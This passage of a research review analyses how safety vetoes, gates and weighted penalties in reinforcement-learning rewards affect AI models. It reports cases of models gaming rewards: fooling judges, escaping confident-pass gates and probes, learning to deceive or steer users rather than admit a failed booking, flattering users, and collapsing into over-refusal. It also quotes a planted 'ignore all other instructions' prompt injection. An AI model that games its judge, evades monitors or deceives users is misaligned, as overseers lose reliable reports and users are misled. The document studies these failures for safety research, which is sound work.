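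The veto is weak, though. Training compares each image with the others made for the same prompt, and the attractive image with garbled writing still scores slightly above its group's average (0 against −0.35), so the preference term would continue to reinforce it a little. That may be tolerable for bad lettering, but a veto on bomb-making instructions should put any answer containing them well below the average.

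### The veto beat the bonus but not the run without either

Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained model's images with the base model's on 1,000 prompts, seeing each pair once in each order. A win rate of 0.5 means no difference. Ban and colleagues repeated the experiment with PickScore, a public preference model, instead of Arena's own.

| How the detectors enter the reward | Arena's preference model | PickScore |
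|---|---|---|
| Bonus for passing | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| Veto on every prompt | 0.559 | 0.570 |
| Veto only where relevant | 0.635 | 0.571 |
| No detectors | 0.642 | 0.581 |

The veto beat the bonus by 11 points with one preference model and 15 with the other. With GPT-5.4 as the second judge, the margins were 9 and 17 points. On 791 prompts from an outside benchmark, the veto scored 0.563 and the bonus 0.467.

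I suspect the bonus worked poorly partly because of its scale. If Ban and colleagues normalised it as they did the other scores, a check that 95% of images pass would separate passing images from failing ones by 4.6 points, more than almost any gain in preference. The comparison would then involve a heavy penalty as well as a different rule.

Applying the veto only where it was relevant helped a lot with Arena's preference model but made no real difference with PickScore, though GPT-5.4 gained about 3 points there. The reasoning is sound either way, because a photographic look that suits a portrait photo is a fault in a storybook illustration.

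The bottom row of the table shows that leaving the detectors out did as well as using the veto. The scores were 0.642 without detectors and 0.635 with the veto, and their 95% intervals overlap almost entirely. On the outside benchmark, the two tied at 0.563. The veto avoided the damage that the bonus did, but it did not make the images better overall than using no detectors. Comparing the veto only with the bonus would not reveal this, which is why replacing a veto and removing it are separate ablations.

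The veto changed what kind of images the model got right. The model without detectors clearly lost to the base model on 204 prompts, and the model with the veto clearly lost to it on 234, but only 92 of these prompts were the same. Clean text accounted for 9% of wins for the model with the veto and 3% for the model without detectors. Faithfulness to the prompt accounted for 16% and 9%. So the veto probably reduced the faults it targeted but made the images somewhat worse in other ways. The win rates can't confirm this, because they don't measure how often the faults appeared.

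Since the two models failed on different prompts, Ban and colleagues averaged their weights. The combined model scored 0.660 with Arena's preference model and 0.626 with PickScore. Averaging two checkpoints of the veto run gave only 0.644 and 0.561, so mixing the rewards seems to matter more than averaging itself. The gain over the better of the two original models is more convincing with PickScore, at 4.5 points, than with Arena's model, at 1.8. Human voters on the live leaderboard gave the base model an Elo rating of 1,133, the model without detectors 1,190 and the combined model 1,202, with a margin of about 13 on the last figure. These ratings are good evidence for the training recipe but very little for the veto, because voters never judged the veto model on its own.

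All of these results come from one random seed. Each win rate is for the best of five checkpoints, chosen with the Gemini judge on the same prompts. The published intervals account for variation in the test prompts but not in training. I would put no weight on differences of a point or two, but the gap between the bonus and the veto is large enough that it would probably appear again in a repeat run.

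### Why a small weight may not save a sum

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show why giving a minor reward less weight may not stop it from taking over a sum under GRPO. They rewarded mathematics models for correct answers and for short ones, with no safety score.

When no answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by answer length, and after GRPO's rescaling a brevity reward of 0.1 affects training as much as one of 0.5. The model learns to guess briefly on hard problems, and the habit spreads to other problems. In one test that rewarded negative numbers as answers, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 ruined a 1.7-billion-parameter model but did not harm a 4-billion-parameter one.

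Trained with equal weights on correctness and brevity, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote bare guesses of about nine tokens. It solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63% after training on correctness alone. With a gate that rewarded brevity only in correct answers, it solved 58%, and its answers were 44% shorter.

Another rule took the smaller of the two scores, so an answer had to be both correct and short to earn anything. It ended at 22%, no better than the sum, because the rule gave little reward for working a problem through at length. It was important for correctness to earn a reward on its own. The nearest safety equivalent would give some reward for a safe refusal, more for a safe and useful answer, and none for an unsafe answer.

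### How strict does the gate have to be?

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared a veto with an average on ordinary text tasks. A judge scored each answer against a checklist, and the system added new rules when it detected the model exploiting a loophole. In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the checklist required only "a script" and the model returned Python code. The system then added a rule that excluded programming scripts.

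When breaking such a rule cancelled the whole reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 5.3 on Arena-Hard and 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following. When the rules were averaged in with the other items, it scored 3.4 and 80.8. These gains are modest, and they depended on good rules. Li, Song and colleagues point out that a veto also makes a bad rule more powerful. The system normally compared the model's answer with a reference answer before deciding that it had found a loophole, and strong judge models agreed with 95% of those decisions. Without the reference, they agreed with 65%, and the InfoBench score fell to 77.4, below the 81.2 of a model trained on the original checklist alone.

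The medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) suggest that the cut-off itself can be soft. In these experiments, a sum over checklist items rewarded the model for adding a lot of advice nobody had asked for. When told "My baby has a fever", the model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

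| Reward | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, all or nothing | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups, partial credit | 36.3 |

Grouping the criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. With the criteria grouped, partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, given a spread of roughly 2 to 3 points between seeds. Judging related criteria together therefore seems to have mattered more than a hard threshold. None of the trained models returned to the untrained model's level, because the group scores were still summed and extra material still raised the score.

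### A curved reward between a sum and a gate

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tried a softer rule in 2025. They kept the sum but bent the harmlessness score before adding it. The shape comes from the Inada conditions in economics, under which the first piece of bread is worth a great deal to a hungry person and each further piece is worth less. In general form, with a threshold $\tau$, a penalty factor $\beta$ and a curvature $\gamma$, the new score is

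$$f(r)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r>\tau\\[2mm] \beta\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau\end{cases}$$

At $\gamma=1$ the upper line becomes $\ln(r-\tau+1)$. The best reported setting was $\tau=0$, $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, so a harmlessness score of −2 becomes −4 and a score of 5 becomes 1.79. The helpfulness score does not change.

Three invented answers show the effect.

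| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Curved reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful but unsafe | 4.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Useful and safe | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | **2.4** |
| Refusal full of disclaimers | −1.0 | 5.0 | **4.0** | 0.8 |

The plain sum ranks the disclaimers first because a very high harmlessness score makes up for a useless answer. The curve flattens that score and ranks the useful, safe answer first. But if the unsafe answer had a helpfulness score of 7, it would still win with a combined score of 3.0.

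The real models behaved similarly. When asked for hot dog toppings, the model trained on the plain sum offered pleasantries and said it was not a doctor, while the model trained on the curved reward suggested onions and garlic powder.

A simpler version kept the doubled penalty for harm but dropped the logarithmic flattening. Counting ties as half a win, it beat the plain sum 57% of the time on harmlessness and 59% on helpfulness, compared with 61% and 52% for the full curve. The simpler version's average is slightly better, so the logarithm may not be needed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose their setting using win rates that exclude ties, and those rates favoured the full curve.

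The appendix gives a reason to be careful with all of these numbers. The search over 24 settings included three with $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0$ and a nonzero threshold. With those values, both lines of the formula reduce to $r-\tau$, the plain reward minus a constant, which doesn't change which model is best. Yet these runs scored between 49% and 55% on harmlessness and between 51% and 63% on helpfulness against the plain sum. The training itself must therefore vary by several points, either by chance or because of how the algorithm handles a shifted reward. The curved reward's 61% on harmlessness is outside the range of these runs, but the helpfulness scores of both the curved reward (52%) and the simpler version (59%) are within it.

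Some runs went badly wrong with no obvious pattern. With $\tau=5$ and $\gamma=1$, helpfulness was 57% at $\beta=1$, 17% at $\beta=2$ and 57% again at $\beta=3$. With $\tau=0$ and no flattening, raising the penalty for harm from 2 to 3 made the model *less* harmless than the plain sum did, at 33%. The ablation in which a milder penalty on harm unexpectedly produced a more evasive model may also have been one of the runs that collapsed.

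## Removing one safety term at a time in agents, image-reading models and robots

Four 2026 papers removed or replaced single parts of a reward in settings beyond ordinary chat: tool-using agents, documents with planted instructions, models that read images, and robots. A fifth used a hard safety gate. None of the five removed a hard gate from a reward built on human preferences, so they provide only indirect evidence about such vetoes. They help explain why some safety signals reduce usefulness and others don't.

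### An all-or-nothing reward for a tool guard

Agents can now fetch new tools from a server as they work, including tools that nobody has checked for the task. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts a guard model on that server. When the agent requests an action, the guard predicts the result, labels it safe, critical or unsafe, and lists the tools that would be dangerous to offer next. The server blocks an action labelled unsafe and hides the listed tools. For example, an agent with administrator access might switch off a firewall to keep its connection. If the guard hides the tool for doing that, the agent can still open the one port it needs.

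Only the guard is trained. Its reward adds a point for the correct label, a score for the list of tools and a score for format. The correct answers come from recorded tasks, so no preference model is involved, and the tool score is an added term with no power of veto. It starts from two errors: the dangerous tools the guard missed, $F_S$, and the harmless tools it hid, $F_U$. Leaving out the constants for ideal error levels, the combined error is

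$$g=\mu\ln\big(e^{\alpha_S F_S/\mu}+e^{\alpha_U F_U/\mu}\big)$$

This is a smooth version of taking the larger error. A falling S-shaped curve then turns $g$ into a score between 0 and 1.

In the ablation, Wang and colleagues replaced this graded score with an all-or-nothing one. The table compares the two scores for ten tools, two of them dangerous, using invented constants ($\mu=0.5$, equal weights, and a curve centred on an error of 2).

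| Tools the guard hides | All-or-nothing | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Both dangerous ones | 1 | 1.00 |
| Both, plus one harmless | 0 | 0.86 |
| One dangerous one | 0 | 0.86 |
| None | 0 | 0.59 |
| All ten | 0 | 0.00 |

The all-or-nothing score treats missed dangers and needless restrictions alike, so it isn't obvious why it would make the guard cautious. One reason is that if the guard hides eight harmless tools, it gains nothing by restoring only seven of them. The format score may then push the guard toward caution, because it requires the guard to hide at least one tool whenever its label isn't "safe". Wang and colleagues attribute the caution to the weak training signal and did not test the format rule separately.

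An all-or-nothing reward can also make a model more cautious when it has a reliable fallback, such as refusing. Suppose a useful answer requires three correct judgements, and the model gets each right 80% of the time. Its answers would average 0.51 under an all-or-nothing reward, because all three judgements must be right, and 0.80 under a reward with partial credit. If a refusal always earns 0.6, the model does better by refusing under the all-or-nothing reward and by answering under partial credit. Qwen's safety-only model, which collapsed into refusal, was in a similar situation.

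Wang and colleagues tested the guard with GPT-4o-mini as the agent on AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks. A lower harm score is better.

| Guard | Harm score | Harmless-task score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Trained with all-or-nothing score | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Trained with graded score | 0.19 | 0.69 |

Both rewards nearly halved the harm score, but only the all-or-nothing one reduced performance on harmless tasks, and its extra caution did not make the system any safer.

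The result was different on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which harm comes from accidents such as misreading a vague instruction. The all-or-nothing score lowered safety from 0.98 to 0.91 and usefulness from 0.15 to 0.08, a drop of about ten tasks on each measure. Wang and colleagues again describe the guard as too conservative, but excess caution alone wouldn't let more accidents through. The guard probably also got worse at distinguishing dangerous tools from harmless ones.

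### Four removals in a reward for outside documents

A document can contain both instructions the user would want the model to follow and instructions an attacker planted. *Identify, Classify, Act* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a model to write an email to a vendor. The forwarded thread contains a request to attach the vendor agreement, but also an instruction to ignore all other instructions and name the antonym of "love". The model should attach the agreement and ignore the planted instruction.

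Their reward is a weighted sum:

$$R=\sum_{\text{useful}}J-\lambda\sum_{\text{harmful}}J+\alpha S$$

For each instruction, $J$ is 1 if a judge model decides that the answer followed it and 0 otherwise. The judge was trained on answers labelled for whether they followed a given instruction, rather than on preferences between answers. $S$ rewards the right format. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, $\lambda$ was 1 and $\alpha$ was 0.5.

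With one instruction of each kind and a perfect format score, the possible rewards are:

| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows only the useful instruction | 1.5 |
| Ignores both | 0.5 |
| Follows both | 0.5 |
| Follows only the harmful instruction | −0.5 |

The sum gives the same reward for obeying both instructions as for ignoring both. A safety gate would rank the two answers that follow the harmful instruction last. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Shi and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 1.2, which breaks the tie in favour of ignoring both instructions.

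Removing four parts of the reward, one at a time, caused four different failures. Without the credit for following useful instructions, the model refused too much. That makes sense, because a model that faces only a penalty does best by ignoring every instruction. Without the penalty for following harmful instructions, it complied too much, since obeying everything then earns the highest reward.

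Removing the judge caused the largest drop in safety. The judge supplies both sums, so this run presumably had little left to learn from except format. Removing the format score barely changed how often the model rejected harmful instructions, but usefulness fell sharply. This is the most surprising of the four results, because the format score doesn't directly measure usefulness.

Shi and colleagues also changed the training documents, which gives a rough idea of how large the first two effects might be. The first sum in the reward is always empty when the documents contain only harmful instructions, and the second sum is always empty when they contain only useful ones. The figures are for the Qwen model.

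| Instructions in the training documents | Harmful ones rejected | Useful ones followed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.2% | 72.5% |
| Harmful only | 92.8% | 74.8% |
| Useful only | 65.8% | 94.6% |
| Both, in separate documents | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Both, in the same document | 91.2% | 89.5% |

The model trained only on harmful instructions followed slightly more useful instructions than the untrained model, although Shi and colleagues say that such training destroys compliance with useful ones. One-sided training mostly failed to improve the behaviour it left out. These runs also changed the examples in the supervised stage, so they only approximate removing a reward term.

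### A risk discount in image-reading models

The dangerous part of a request can be in an image. In an example from *SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the user asks how to buy the object in the first image from the platform in the second. The images show a pistol and an illicit online market. Ma and colleagues train models to describe the images before answering, so that the danger appears in words.

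Their reward has three parts. A format check acts as a hard gate: if the answer is malformed, it earns no other reward. The answer reward multiplies usefulness by a discount for risk:

$$R_{\text{ans}}=u\,\gamma^{h}$$

A judge model scores usefulness $u$ and risk $h$ from 0 to 5, and $\gamma$ is 0.35. The caption reward multiplies a score for detail by 1 if a second model, which sees only the caption, reaches the same safety verdict as the answer, and by 0 otherwise.

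Risk sharply reduces the reward. An answer with a usefulness of 5 scores 5 with no risk, 1.75 at a risk of 1, and 0.03 at a risk of 5. A safe answer with a usefulness of 3 scores 3, so it easily beats a dangerous answer with a usefulness of 5.

But the discount never reaches zero, so a flat refusal, which has a usefulness of zero, scores slightly below a fully dangerous answer unless the judge also gives that answer zero for usefulness. Ma and colleagues normalise each part of the reward within a group of eight answers. If a group contained only flat refusals and dangerous answers, normalisation could turn the dangerous answers' lead of 0.03 into a strong push towards them. A refusal that explains the problem or offers a legal alternative avoids this, because the judge gives it some credit for usefulness.

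The ablation removed one part at a time. Each cell gives the change in percentage points when the model answers directly, then the change when it writes a caption first. Usefulness is the average score on six tests of visual understanding.

| Removed | Safety | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward | −5.31 / −6.49 | −1.66 / −1.32 |
| Caption reward | −1.97 / −2.53 | −1.86 / −2.41 |
| Separate normalisation of each part | −2.74 / −2.02 | −0.27 / +0.42 |

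Removing the answer reward reduces safety the most. That reward also contains the usefulness score, so a drop in both safety and usefulness is unsurprising, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the risk discount. When Ma and colleagues repeated a shorter training run with three random seeds, the standard deviation was about 1.1 points for safety and 1.5 for usefulness. The safety losses in the first row are therefore convincing, but the usefulness losses could be noise.

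Changing the strength of the discount tests the risk part more directly. With captions, a harsher $\gamma$ of 0.20 raised safety by 1.68 points and lowered usefulness by 0.45. A milder $\gamma$ of 0.50 lowered safety by 1.45 and left usefulness almost unchanged. These changes are in the expected direction, but they are not much larger than the variation between seeds.

The most relevant test for vetoes replaced the product with a weighted sum, $\alpha u-\beta h$. With captions, the sum made the model 5.13 points *safer* and less useful. Without captions, it made the model 2 points less safe. The model trained on the sum also refused more often:

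| Test | Refusals with sum | Refusals with product |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet (ordinary questions) | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| VLSBench | 29.6% | 21.7% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 56.3% | 49.6% |
| FigStep (harmful text inside images) | 63.4% | 55.2% |

This sum seems to have encouraged caution, although the usual worry is that a sum lets usefulness offset harm. A sum can go negative, so a flat refusal with a score of zero scores higher than any answer whose risk penalty exceeds its credit for usefulness. Under the product, a flat refusal never scores higher than an answer with any usefulness. The result shows that replacing a product with a sum can shift the balance between usefulness and caution in either direction. It doesn't show that sums are generally safer, because the outcome must depend on the weights, which Ma and colleagues leave out.

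### When collisions get in the way of the task

In robotics, an unsafe action can also make the task fail. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The model practises inside a learned video simulator, which predicts what the camera would see after each movement. A classifier estimates whether the task has succeeded, and a predictor estimates the chance of touching an obstacle at each step. Both learned from labelled recordings, so the rewards estimate physical outcomes instead of preferences.

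The safety cost of an attempt is the average over its 16 riskiest steps. Training multiplies this cost by a Lagrange multiplier and subtracts it from the task reward. The multiplier adapts as in Safe RLHF, with a budget of 0.2 for the average cost.

The ablations cover one simulated task, in which the arm must move a bowl onto a plate without touching a nearby obstacle. Task success counts every completed attempt, and safe success counts only those without a collision.

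| Version | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60% | 48% |
| No adaptive multiplier | 68% | 46% |
| No safety constraint | 40% | 34% |
| No task reward | 3% | 3% |

Without the adaptive multiplier, the robot completed its task more often but was slightly less likely to complete it safely. With the full method, it completed the task in 60% of trials, including 12% with a collision. Without the multiplier, those figures were 68% and 22%. The share of completed tasks that involved a collision therefore rose from 20% to 32%, a larger change than the drop in safe success suggests.

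If each figure comes from 50 or 100 attempts, the two-point difference in safe success is only one or two attempts and could be chance, as could the eight-point gain in task success.

Removing the constraint lowered task success by 20 points, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance. *SafeDojo* explains that collisions can block the arm, loosen its grip or knock the bowl out of place, so a shortcut past the obstacle can end in failure. Chat models have no direct equivalent, since a dangerous instruction doesn't stop the model from finishing a useful-looking answer.

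The run without a task reward more closely resembles a chat model's collapse into refusal. The robot completed almost nothing, and its average attempt lasted 298 steps, up from 203.

The starting weight on safety affected results more than whether the weight adapted during training. All the runs in the table started at 0.3. Starting the full method at 0.2 raised task success to 74% and safe success to 58%, while starting at 0.6 lowered them to 36% and 26%. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, so the weight had little time to move away from a poor starting value, and the designers still had to choose that value.

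### SafeCtrl-RL's untested gate

Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, use a true safety gate, but they train a small selector instead of the language model. The selector chooses among eleven ways of rewriting the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the conversation. If an answer scores too low, the selector changes the prompt and the model tries again.

Gemini 2.0 Flash judges each answer's quality $q$ and safety $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1. With the chosen settings, the reward is

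$$r=\begin{cases}q^{6}s^{4} & \text{if every critical safety score is at least }\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold such as 0.8. The product is already severe. An answer with perfect quality and a safety score of 0.79 would earn 0.39 without the gate, and one with a safety score of 0.5 would earn 0.06. The gate should matter most when an answer fails one critical check but still has a high overall safety score.

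Orme and colleagues did not isolate the gate's effect. Their main experiments compare the whole system with fixed rewriting rules and other prompt optimisers, and their tuning runs vary only the weight and sharpness of the product. The nearest thing to an ablation is the set of tuning runs that gave quality all the weight. The exponent on $s$ is then zero, so the gate is the only part of the reward that protects safety. On one small model, four such runs scored between 0.615 and 0.727, compared with 0.833 for the chosen settings. (Orme and colleagues quote 0.34 for a fifth, but the same number appears in their worked example of the formula, so it may be a slip.)

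Those scores combine safety and quality, so they can't show which one fell. Orme and colleagues also define the performance score as the reward itself, so changing the exponents may have changed the measure as well as the training.

Even the trained selector added little beyond the best fixed rule. Across four small models, the average score was 0.305 without any safeguard, 0.807 with the best fixed rule and 0.818 with the selector. The fixed rules used the same judge and had the same chance to retry, so most of the improvement seems to come from checking answers and retrying rather than from anything the selector learned from the gated reward.

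### When safety and usefulness move together

Removing a term reduced both safety and usefulness when the term provided information about both, as SafeCap's answer reward did, or when unsafe actions spoiled the task, as collisions did for the robot. The tool guard also became less safe and less useful on accidental harm, probably because it chose tools less accurately.

Safety and helpfulness diverged when the change altered the balance between them. Dropping the robot's adaptive multiplier favoured finishing the task, and SafeCap's weighted sum favoured caution when the model wrote captions. In the work on outside documents, removing either the credit or the penalty left the model with a one-sided incentive. A dash in the table means that the researchers highlight only the other measure.

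| Removed or replaced | Type of signal | Change in safety | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool guard: graded score made all-or-nothing, AgentHarm | Added term, labelled answers | None (harm score 0.19) | −0.10 |
| Same change, ToolEmu | Added term, labelled answers | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Outside documents: credit for useful instructions | Weighted term, trained judge | – | Over-refusal |
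| Outside documents: penalty for harmful instructions | Weighted term, trained judge | Over-compliance | – |
| Outside documents: judge | Source of both terms above | Largest fall | – |
| Outside documents: format score | Weighted term, format | Almost none | Collapse |
| Image reader: answer reward | Weighted term, judge model | −5.31 / −6.49 points | −1.66 / −1.32 points |
| Image reader: product replaced by sum, with captions | Soft veto, judge model | +5.13 points | Lower |
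| Robot: adaptive multiplier | Changing weight, predicted contact | −2 points (safe success) | +8 points |
| Robot: safety constraint | Weighted term, predicted contact | −14 points (safe success) | −20 points |
| Prompt selector: safety gate | Hard gate, judge model | Not tested | Not tested |

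## Models that learn to satisfy the veto without being safe

A veto acts only on harm that its judge detects, so a harmful answer that the judge passes keeps its full reward. Every judge misses some harmful answers. Llama 2's threshold, for example, had a recall of only 0.55. Researchers usually measure these misses on a fixed set of answers, but training makes high-scoring answers more common, including harmful ones that the judge has missed.

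### How a judge's misses can multiply

Suppose a model answers risky prompts safely 80% of the time and harmfully 20% of the time, and the judge misses a tenth of the harmful answers. As in the pyrotechnics example, a safe answer has a helpfulness score of 0.6 and a harmful one has 0.9. A gate gives every flagged answer a reward of zero. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling. That factor is about 20 for a safe answer, 1 for a flagged one and about 90 for a harmful one that the judge misses.

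The table compares a judge that always misses the same kind of harmful answer with a judge that has a random one-in-ten chance of passing any harmful answer.

| | Before training | After, consistent misses | After, random misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 80% | 89.0% | 98.1% |
| Harmful, caught | 18% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Harmful, missed | 2% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Share of harm the judge misses | 10% | 91% | 10% |

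With consistent misses, total harm still falls from 20% to 11%, but the harm the judge can't detect grows fivefold. Anyone relying on the judge would think harm had dropped from 18% to 1%. With random misses, a harmful answer gets an average reward of only 0.09 whatever its form, so the model has nothing to exploit.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems where it could cheat, and penalised it when a judge detected cheating. Simulated judges that erred at random 10% or 30% of the time did at least as well as real judges of similar or higher accuracy. A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work.

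The miss rate can grow quickly. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) rewarded small models for maths answers that a judge accepted without seeing the correct result. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of a 0.5-billion-parameter model's wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 27% to 86% within 150 steps, while the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the share accepted rose from 16% to 47%. These runs had no KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour, and safety is harder to define than a correct maths answer, so the numbers won't carry over directly to safety vetoes.

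### Vetoing conversations before training

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of a veto under this kind of pressure, using a filter on the training data. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from users simulated by language models. The conversations covered therapy, bookings, advice on risky habits and politics. The best-rated sixteenth of these served as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

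Many of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. For instance, a user who wanted to keep gambling gave high ratings to encouragement, and the model learned to provide it within a few rounds. Even when only 2% of therapy users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognise them from their profiles and behaved properly with everyone else.

As a remedy, Williams and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. They tried four versions:

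- The general prompt asked whether the chatbot's responses were harmful or inappropriate, and the filter discarded the conversations that GPT-4o-mini said were.
- The written principles replaced that question with a long list of standards on matters such as honesty, privacy and medical advice.
- The five-point scale asked for a harm rating, and the filter discarded any conversation that scored above 2.
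- The negative-example version used the general prompt but added vetoed conversations to the bad examples instead of discarding them.

The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour compared with training without them, but no version was clearly best. The five-point scale and the negative examples each had advantages, but these were not additive when Williams and colleagues combined the two.

The results were worst on the booking task, where the booking tool always returned an error that users couldn't see. Without a veto, the model learned to claim falsely that the booking had gone through. With a veto, it stopped making this claim but learned to steer users away from booking, so the failure never came up. Steering is harder to detect than a false claim, and users still don't find out about the error.

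Williams and colleagues had expected the veto to work here, because GPT-4o-mini was shown the failed tool calls and was told that hiding errors counted as deception. They found two problems. In the booking and advice tasks, the veto model often missed subtle steering, so the harmful conversations stayed in the training data. In the therapy and political tasks, it removed most of the harmful conversations, which were often a large share of the total, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

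The second problem can arise even when the judge makes no obvious mistakes. If users give higher ratings to conversations that come closer to the limit of what the judge permits, training on the highest-rated permitted conversations will push the model towards that limit, and the finished model can easily cross it.

This veto filtered data without changing reward scores, so it could not push the model away from a flagged answer the way a gate in the reward can. (Arena's one-sided veto on images was between the two, since it could remove a positive score but not make it negative.) The negative-example version comes closest to a penalty, but it did not clearly beat the others.

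Wong and colleagues later compared dropping flagged answers with penalising them. With a language model as the judge, dropping them brought no benefit. With a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity, the results were more mixed. Dropping answers stopped the model from learning to change that activity to escape the probe, but cheating the probe had missed from the start could still spread. Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better up to a point, but under the harshest setting, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only incorrect answers.

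OpenAI met a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter people and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The signals evidently traded off against each other, as they do in a weighted sum. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

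### The confidence gate in Jev-as-a-Reward

If a judge gives a confidence level with each verdict, that confidence could, in principle, be used to flag the answers it is likely to get wrong for further review. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with Jev, a commercial "decision model". Such models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*). They are very cheap, and Jev could score a whole training run for about $2.

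Jev estimates the probability $p$ that an answer meaningfully helps someone cause harm. Its confidence is

$$c=\max(p,\,1-p)$$

and the gate accepts its verdict if $c$ is at least 0.93. An answer with $p=0.03$ has a confidence of 0.97 and passes with no further check. One with $p=0.30$ has a confidence of only 0.70, so in some of the runs it goes to a stronger judge. A harmful answer with $p=0.03$ is a "confident miss", and the stronger judge never sees it. Lee and colleagues use "gate escape" for the case in which training moves the model's harmful answers into this blind spot.

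The gate decides which judge's verdict counts, and the reward then acts as a veto. On harmful prompts, the reward was $1-p$ and included no helpfulness score that a veto could cancel. A second version, closer to a hard gate, rounded this reward to 1 if $p$ was below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. On other prompts, the model was rewarded for not refusing, and one version added a helpfulness score.

Lee and colleagues propose four checks:

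1. Before training, fix the wording of the question and choose the lowest threshold at which the judge's confident verdicts are at least 95% correct on 100 labelled answers.
2. Run the judge on a larger set of human-labelled answers to see which kind of mistake it makes.
3. During training, use two other judges, which play no part in the reward, to track the harm that the gate confidently passes.
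4. Have people label a sample of answers from the end of training, including ones that the judge passed confidently.

They set only the first rule in advance and derived the other criteria from their results, so the protocol still needs to be tested on a new case.

The second check found that Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. A stricter threshold of 0.99 cut the misses to 1.9% but left 63% of all answers for the stronger judge. A new version of Jev came out during the study, and rescoring 4,324 answers with it cost 14 cents. The new version made 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one, so the update had not fixed the weakness.

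### When the share rises but the amount falls

The share of harmful answers that a judge misses can grow simply because training removes the ones it catches. Suppose that, in the worked example, every passed answer gets a reward of 1 and every flagged answer gets 0, with no helpfulness score. The share of harmful answers that the judge misses then rises from 10% to 94%, but these missed answers only go from 2.0% to 2.4% of all answers. Lee and colleagues therefore track both the share and the amount. They call it concentration if the share rises while the amount falls, and escape if the amount clearly rises.

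The training runs used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For three of the Llama runs, the table compares results on harmful prompts in the first 50 steps with those in the second half of training. Qwen3Guard, one of the two outside judges, labeled which answers were harmful.

| Reward | Harmful answers | Share that Jev confidently passed | Confidently passed harm, as a share of all answers |
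|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Rounded, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Rounded, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

The amount of confidently passed harm fell in all 11 runs that used the probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically clear in seven of them. It clearly rose in both runs that used the rounded reward, although the judge was the same. The rounded reward would still have looked like an improvement on an ordinary benchmark, because successful attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

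Rounding probably does damage because it removes small differences in probability. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight have $p=0.01$ and a harmful one has $p=0.05$. The gate passes all eight. With the probability as the reward, the harmful answer gets 0.95 and the others get 0.99. GRPO's rescaling turns that gap into a score of about −2.6 for the harmful answer, which pushes the model strongly away from it. With the rounded reward, all eight get 1 and the model learns nothing from the group. In the Llama runs, 92% of groups on harmful prompts had identical rewards after rounding, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was the probability.

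This mechanism works only if the judge is at least slightly less confident about harmful answers than about safe ones. It does not protect against harmful answers that the judge rates as entirely safe.

The next table gives the final Llama results for two runs of each design. Over-refusal is measured on a hard set of harmless prompts, and the win rate compares the trained model's answers to general requests with those it gave before training.

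| Reward | Successful attacks | Over-refusal | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
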